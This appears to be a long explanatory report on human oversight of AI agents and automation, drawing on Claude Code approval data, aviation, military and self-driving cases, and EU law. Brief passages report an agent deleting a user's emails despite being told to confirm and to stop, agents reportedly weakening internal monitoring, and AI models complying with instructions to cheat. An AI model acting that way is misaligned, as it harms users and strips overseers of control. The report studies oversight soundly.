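### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. At the time, users had to approve each action by default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

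Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but if so, the rise isn't evidence that experienced users supervise more closely, because they interrupt actions they would once have refused to approve. Most interruptions also don't seem to be about danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces a list of common reasons, in which 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

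The agent can also hand a decision back by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Anthropic also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the hardest tasks, at 67 per cent, than on the simplest, at 87 per cent. A long task has too many steps for a person to approve each one, so people may be checking least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to repair.

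*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which the autonomy they gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as testing and security work, accounted for about 2 per cent. A company that leaves the choice to individuals will therefore have some who supervise an activity closely and others who barely supervise it.

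Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code. Only 20 per cent of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely, not less, to approve actions without close review. They may use agents in riskier ways, although the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these findings are based on developers' own accounts.

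### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were clicking without reading, which may be right, but the approval rate alone can't prove it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one of the bad requests. Somebody has to know which requests were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

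People may also read permission requests selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 77 per cent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent at unexpected requests. If most requests are to read a file in the project folder, someone who approves those without checking and studies the rest will have a very high approval rate and may still be doing the job well. However, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default.

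In Anthropic's own figures, users of the same product rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, a very different rate from the one for commands. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and there are fewer of them. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

### Planting a dangerous command

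Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran through a research vendor. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

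Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

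The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If an objection from either the automated reviewer or a tester had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, would have been blocked, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone. Testers caught 14 per cent of all commands but only 5 per cent of those the reviewer missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

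Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work for hours without interruption. It announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either reviewer would have blocked a harmless one. Still, the gap is so large that these problems would have to be serious to explain it.

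Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

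By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Whether to ask a person to approve an action depends on how well that person will check it. Suppose an action goes wrong once in 1,000 times, and each mistake costs $5,000 to repair. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of mistakes saves $3.50 per request on average, and one who catches 13.6 per cent saves 68 cents. If each check takes a dollar's worth of time, only the first reviewer is worth paying for. If a mistake costs $500,000, even the second saves $68 per request. An organisation might therefore ask for approval of far fewer actions, choose those that could do the most damage, and hope that people read the requests more carefully because there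 are few of them.

### Rules written in advance

People could also decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

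One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
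| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people who decided on every action. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test that. She assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. After she corrected for the number of comparisons, the difference between this group and automated review could be due to chance.

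Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the ride the user needed as well as the lounge pass. People will keep a decision for themselves unless a limit can separate the actions they want from the ones they don't. "Never spend more than $40 without asking, and only on transport" would have let the agent book a ride for up to $40 and stopped it from buying the lounge pass.

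Yan's automated reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who then approved 46 per cent of them. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer could block an action without consulting anyone. Much of an automated reviewer's protection may therefore depend on whether it makes the final decision or passes it to a person who tends to say yes. Some of the seven actions were harmless, though, so a user who approved a call to the airport had not necessarily made a mistake.

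### Two air-defence systems and two cockpits

Armed forces and aircraft makers faced similar choices long before AI agents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Operators of either system can identify targets themselves, have the system identify threats while a person decides whether to fire, or let it fire on its own unless a person halts it.

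In 2002, Army guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified two allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in the mode that requires a person to decide, but the operators had learned to react fast and trust the system, and they confirmed the wrong target.

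The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors helped identify each contact, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew reported a descending military aircraft when Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian one.

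These cases show that the same technical options can lead to very different jobs for the people who use them. It is hard to predict from a label such as "requires human approval" what an operator will do after years of drills. The cases can't show which service delegated better, because they come from different wars, the Navy's manual dates from after the *Vincennes* disaster, and nobody knows how many mistakes each arrangement prevented.

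Airbus and Boeing differ over whether a pilot can override the flight computer's limits. Airbus sets hard limits, so the computer won't carry out a command that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn the pilot and resist the command but can be overridden. Hard limits protect better against pilot error, but soft limits let the pilot act when the computer is wrong. Both companies' aircraft are very safe, so their safety records don't show which approach is better.

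Kahn and colleagues argue that trouble comes when a company departs from its approach without making that clear to the people who rely on it. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down in certain conditions. Pilots could override it, in keeping with Boeing's approach, but Boeing had not told them enough about it, and the right to override is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know what is moving the controls. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, US investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing had assumed.

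### Changing the terms during the job

An organisation can use different arrangements within a single task. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied this for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, using a fleet of uncrewed naval boats as an example. They first designed two displays. With one, the system proposed tasks and a person chose among them. With the other, the person set goals, and the system chose and began tasks that the person could then stop. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that went from calm to an acute threat, and neither display was clearly better throughout.

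The researchers then combined the two in a mixed design. The system gathers and interprets information by itself, but the person can look at the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions and gives its reasons, and the person can overrule the ranking. The system carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, but needs a person's approval for actions that could endanger people or escalate a conflict. Commanders choose these settings before the mission and can lock the most critical actions so that nobody can make them automatic during the mission.

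The design by van Tuijn and colleagues includes "human-approved execution", in which the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator who is dealing with another boat when the countdown ends therefore "approves" the action by not responding. This may be acceptable for a routine patrol, but the navy should probably remove the countdown for a warning shot.

Only four experts tried the designs, and the researchers say they haven't fully evaluated their claims about the mixed version. They also warn of mode confusion, in which an operator loses track of which decisions the machine is making.

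Someone also has to decide when to change the machine's level of control. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system makes the change, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. Studies comparing the two have generally found that people perform better and have less work when they make the change themselves, because they can anticipate it. But there are few such studies, and an operator who badly needs the machine to take over more may be too busy to arrange it. One compromise is a "playbook" of prepared routines, which lets an operator hand over a whole manoeuvre with a single choice.

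An organisation could also give a machine more authority as the machine builds a record of correct decisions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models an organisation that adjusts how much it delegates to an AI as it learns from the results. This works best for frequent decisions with small consequences. After 300 correct decisions in a row, an organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If it can tolerate only one error in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 correct decisions in a row. Until then, it has to either risk those errors or have people check every decision. A change in the software, or in the cases it handles, may make the earlier record useless.

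### What happens to human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how giving an AI authority affects the person who works with it. In its model, which builds on Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority, the AI has the same goals as the organisation. The person has somewhat different preferences and has to be motivated to investigate.

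Suppose the AI knows the best choice 90 per cent of the time. If it has the authority to decide, the person's own research matters only in the other 10 per cent of cases, so research is worth 0.1 times the benefit of getting the choice they prefer. If the person has the authority instead, they can also use their research to replace the AI's choice in the 90 per cent of cases where it knows the best one. Suppose the AI's choice would give them 60 per cent of the benefit, so that replacing it gains them the remaining 40 per cent. Research is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 times the benefit, which gives the person more than four times as much reason to investigate.

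A better AI can therefore reduce human effort. If the AI with authority knew the best choice only 60 per cent of the time, the person's research would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.1. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that needs people's effort is more likely to let them decide, and may even invest less in the AI's reliability or choose a biased AI. The bias gives the person a reason to learn enough to overrule it.

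The conclusion follows from the paper's assumptions, and the paper does not test it on real workers. It also fits some jobs better than others. A buyer choosing among suppliers may have a favourite and work hard to justify it, but someone checking an agent's commands has no such preference. Being able to refuse commands did not give Anthropic's testers enough reason to read them. An organisation shouldn't make a safety system less reliable to keep people interested unless it has good evidence that the extra attention would prevent more harm than the extra faults would cause.

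### Taking control back

A person can take over safely only if the warning comes early enough for them to notice it, understand the situation and act. The research mentioned earlier on drivers of automated cars suggests that someone busy with another task often needs about 27 seconds to recover from it. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 800 metres in that time, so if the system detects a problem 200 metres ahead, alerting the driver won't solve it.

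Some failures come without warning. When Air France flight 447 was over the Atlantic in 2009, ice made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand, and their actions stalled the aircraft. A stall warning sounded, but amid so many other alerts that they did not grasp what was happening, and the aircraft crashed. The pilots clearly had the authority to take control, but they lacked an understanding of the aircraft's state and perhaps recent practice in flying it by hand.

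Better displays would solve only part of this problem. As the National Academies point out, clear information about what a machine is doing helps only once someone looks at it, and people who oversee reliable automation will usually be attending to something else. The Academies call for new ways to help people regain awareness quickly, because existing research doesn't provide them.

If a person doesn't have time to take over, the machine must either wait safely or act alone. Some US fighter aircraft take control from the pilot when they are about to hit the ground. The Academies report that this system has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A driverless car can sometimes pull over, and a coding agent can usually stop. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who returns to the screen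 has plenty of time to decide, but may have to judge requests from a task they haven't followed for hours.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system, neither system is complete, and the employee who takes over has to know which records have moved. An agent can make the takeover easier by working in stages that each leave the records usable, and by listing what it has finished and which steps are irreversible.

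People also need a stop command that works regardless of how the agent interprets it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as wider permission than it intended, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An agent may not follow an instruction given in a conversation, but software outside the agent can block a deletion or cut off the agent's access. In the database example, the limit of 50 deletions a day should be set in the database, where the agent can't change it.

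Being able to undo an action can make up for not being warned about it. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, so that an agent's mistakes could be undone. The researchers suggest that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible. Organisations can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. An email program can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a database can hide an account for 30 days before deleting it. But undoing an action gets harder as other people build on it. If staff have merged a customer's orders into the wrong account and shipped the goods, restoring the deleted account won't bring the goods back.

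Taking back a whole class of decisions requires enough people to make them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day that would each take a person three minutes. That is 50 hours of work, a full day's work for more than six people. A company that has kept two people practiced at handling these requests can take back about a third of them immediately if the agent starts to fail. It should decide beforehand which requests those will be, giving priority to those where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and let the others wait.

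## Does the person held responsible have the power to act?

A company can give a machine the authority to delete accounts or drive a car, but nobody can discipline, sue or prosecute the machine if something goes wrong. A person or an organisation has to answer for the result instead. That person is often the overseer, who may have had little control over what happened.

### When one party acts and another answers

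When one party carries out a task and another is responsible for the outcome, human factors researchers call it an authority–responsibility mismatch. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) uses "authority" to mean the assignment to carry out a task, which is narrower than the right to decide, and "responsibility" to mean accountability for the outcome to an employer, a regulator or the law. A mismatch creates extra work that a chart of who does what won't show, because the responsible party has to find out what the other is doing, monitor it and perhaps step in.

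Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They divided the work into eight groups of tasks, such as controlling speed, and combined five ways of assigning the tasks with five ways of assigning responsibility. In one combination, the crews carried out all eight groups while the controller stayed responsible for all of them and so had to monitor everything. Across the 25 combinations, the total demands on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. The simulated people never made mistakes or fell behind, so the results show where monitoring work arises but not whether a real person could keep up with it.

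*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) includes these mismatches among eight issues to measure when dividing work between people and automation. Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, describes how to count them. If the autopilot controls airspeed and the pilot answers for it, that is one mismatch, and each airspeed check the pilot has to make because of it is part of the extra work it creates. An organisation could make the same count before it introduces an AI agent, to see how many mismatches it is giving to each person. It can't remove them all, because the agent will never be accountable.

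### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator. It can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator is the person closest to the accident and the easiest to describe in a headline.

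One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators who cut back the cooling water had no direct indicator of its level. A pipe at the plant had been clogging for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the system, wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

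An operator's mistake can be real even if a manager made it likely, so showing that the manager was also at fault doesn't clear the operator. Calling someone a moral crumple zone requires showing that they received more blame than their control over events justified, and there is no agreed way to measure blame or control.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as its overseer. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

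| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Looking at the road |
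| 0.02 | | Begins to steer away |

The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The designers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

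Vasquez had to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Two people had shared this work until about five months earlier, when Uber gave all of it to one person because the tablet had made the recording easier.

Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test on a closed track also found that the system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

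A camera in each car recorded the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the videos. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it, but it had little chance of catching them without checking the videos.

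### Who answered for the death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to guard against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were that Herzberg crossed in front of the car while impaired by drugs and that Arizona supervised the testing of automated vehicles too loosely. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign legal blame.

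Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while a television show played on her own phone, but the NTSB had concluded that she was looking towards her own phone. One of her lawyers argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

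Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she had some control. But she had no control over the one-second delay, Volvo's braking system or the number of people in the car. Different choices about these might have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking down. Nobody was held responsible in the criminal case for the choices that were made.

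Uber could also foresee the problem more easily than any one operator. Suppose an operator looks away at a dangerous moment on one trip in 10,000. Someone who has driven the route 73 times will probably never have done so, but Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so there would have been about five such moments. A company that relies on people to stay attentive can expect lapses across its fleet, even if it can't predict who will have the next one.

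When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also gradually removed the delay. These changes don't excuse Vasquez, but they show how much of the risk the company had the power to reduce.

### What European law requires

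The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

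Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk.

These articles cover much of what Vasquez's lawyers said she lacked, but they leave a good deal to interpretation, including how much time counts as "support". A recruiter might have the authority to reject an AI system's ranking of candidates but have only about a minute and a half for each application, because she has to get through 300 in an eight-hour day.

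Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should therefore take their deadlines from the current consolidated text, not older guides.

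### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published a review of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable because a human is supposedly in charge. A welfare office might then introduce a system it would have rejected without human oversight, and blame its staff for the errors they miss.

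Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raises related concerns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists 12 assumptions that it considers mistaken:

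| Subject | Mistaken assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will operate only in the conditions its designers planned for; it will hand unusual cases to a person |
| People working with the system | It doesn't influence their judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; they have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; they have the means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a poor system |
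| The overseer | They know what to do; they are able to do it; they have fitting intentions |

The EDPS gives examples of overseers who lacked power in practice. When the British exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal right to override it. But they were overworked and had little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

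According to the EDPS, staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people debt notices based on mismatched income records, had the power and the understanding to correct errors. But managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them. Training them to recognise errors would have achieved little while the targets gave them an incentive to skip proper reviews.

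The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can compensate. Democracies limit officials' terms, make them give reasons, have groups take important decisions and let courts review the results, because they don't assume that officials are wise and honest. Laux proposes applying the same "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI. The organisational psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleagues argue for aligning control with accountability among developers and users of AI.

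Green and Laux both want to stop relying on one person's vigilance. They differ mainly on where to start. Green asks whether a government should use the algorithm at all, while Laux asks how to organise oversight that the law already requires. Laux's approach could improve the Polish system by giving advisers a body outside their own office to appeal to. It would be less useful if the categories were a poor way to allocate help, because a well-run review would then apply a bad rule more consistently.

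Outside reviewers may also be necessary because employees tend to adopt their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer with the same employer and the same targets might well do the same.

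### Does accountability make people more careful?

Holding overseers accountable may not make them check automation more carefully. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often against other information and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Either way, an employer can't count on an instruction to make pilots feel accountable.

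Expecting individual feedback did improve monitoring in the experiments where two people shared a task, but professional pilots probably already expect to answer for their mistakes. Accountability may therefore help most where nobody could previously tell who had done the work.

Holding overseers responsible can also discourage them from intervening. They can blame the system if they accept a wrong recommendation, but not if they override a correct one. The EDPS notes that operators may not override an output because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Reviewing only overrides will strengthen that fear. An organisation could instead review a random sample of all decisions, so that accepting the system's output is no safer for the overseer than rejecting it.

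### Delegation and dishonesty

People who give a machine its instructions may also feel less responsible for what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies of this with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them.

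About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each roll. Others set only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and between 12 and 16 per cent of them were honest. Setting a goal lets a person benefit from a lie without spelling it out.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents to carry out. When told to cheat fully, AI models were much more likely than people to comply. Staff might refuse an employer's dishonest orders, so giving those orders to a machine instead may remove a check on the employer. Explicit prohibitions made the models cheat less but usually didn't stop them.

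These were small payments in artificial tasks, and nobody was supervising a dangerous system. But a manager who tells an agent to "clear the backlog by Friday" can similarly benefit when the agent skips checks, without having asked it to. If the company holds only the overseer responsible for the agent's output, it will overlook the person who set the goal. It should therefore record who instructed the agent, what the instructions were, and who approved the result.

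### The right to stop work

Many dangerous industries give workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a job without asking permission if they believe it is unsafe. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to grant it to everyone on site and to protect those who use it from reprisals. The sailor who could halt flight operations on an aircraft carrier had the same right.

Production pressure makes people reluctant to use their power to stop work, partly because the cost of stopping is certain and visible while the benefit is usually invisible. Suppose that halting a job costs $10,000 and an accident would cost $1 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 per cent. If workers stop whenever the chance is 2 per cent, each $10,000 stop saves the company $20,000 in expected losses. Yet in 49 cases out of 50 there would have been no accident, so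 the stop will look like a waste of money.

A manager who judges each stop by whether it proved necessary will criticise workers for good decisions. After a few such conversations, workers may wait until they are nearly certain of danger, which may be too late. Psychological safety helps, but workers also need a manager who judges a stop by what they knew at the time, and a schedule with room for some delay. If a team loses its bonus whenever it misses a deadline, anyone considering a stop has to think about colleagues' pay as well as the risk.

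The same applies to people who oversee AI. A stop button gives them the technical means to intervene, but they have good reason not to press it if their employer measures only the number of cases processed. Years without anyone using the right to stop are a warning sign. They could also mean that the work is safe, so an organisation would need to ask people about times when they considered stopping and decided against it.

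### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The newspaper's account of how this happened relies heavily on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

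The officials described a series of failures. US intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier, but satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven, the military's AI-enabled planning software, as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and became a recommended target for the first day.

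Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

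*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. But that authority offers little protection if the person using it has a file that wrongly describes a school as a military facility and no time to look further.

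There was little time to check each target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and software had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Independently checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working a 12-hour shift. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and according to the officials, nobody from any such team reviewed the site. These reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school.

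In Tempe, one person bore criminal responsibility for a death that several decisions had made more likely. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab strike when the newspaper published its account in September. United Nations investigators said that month that the country had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings by early December, so outsiders could not check the officials' account or establish who had both the information and the authority to take the school off the list.

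## How can weak points in oversight be found before an accident?

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. Such a gap can last for years because each side thinks the other is doing the check. Safety engineers have methods for finding these gaps on paper, and organisations can also test their overseers while a system is running.

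### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally judged a system's safety by estimating how often each of its parts will fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that this approach misses many accidents in complex systems, because people, software and machines can interact dangerously even when each works as intended.

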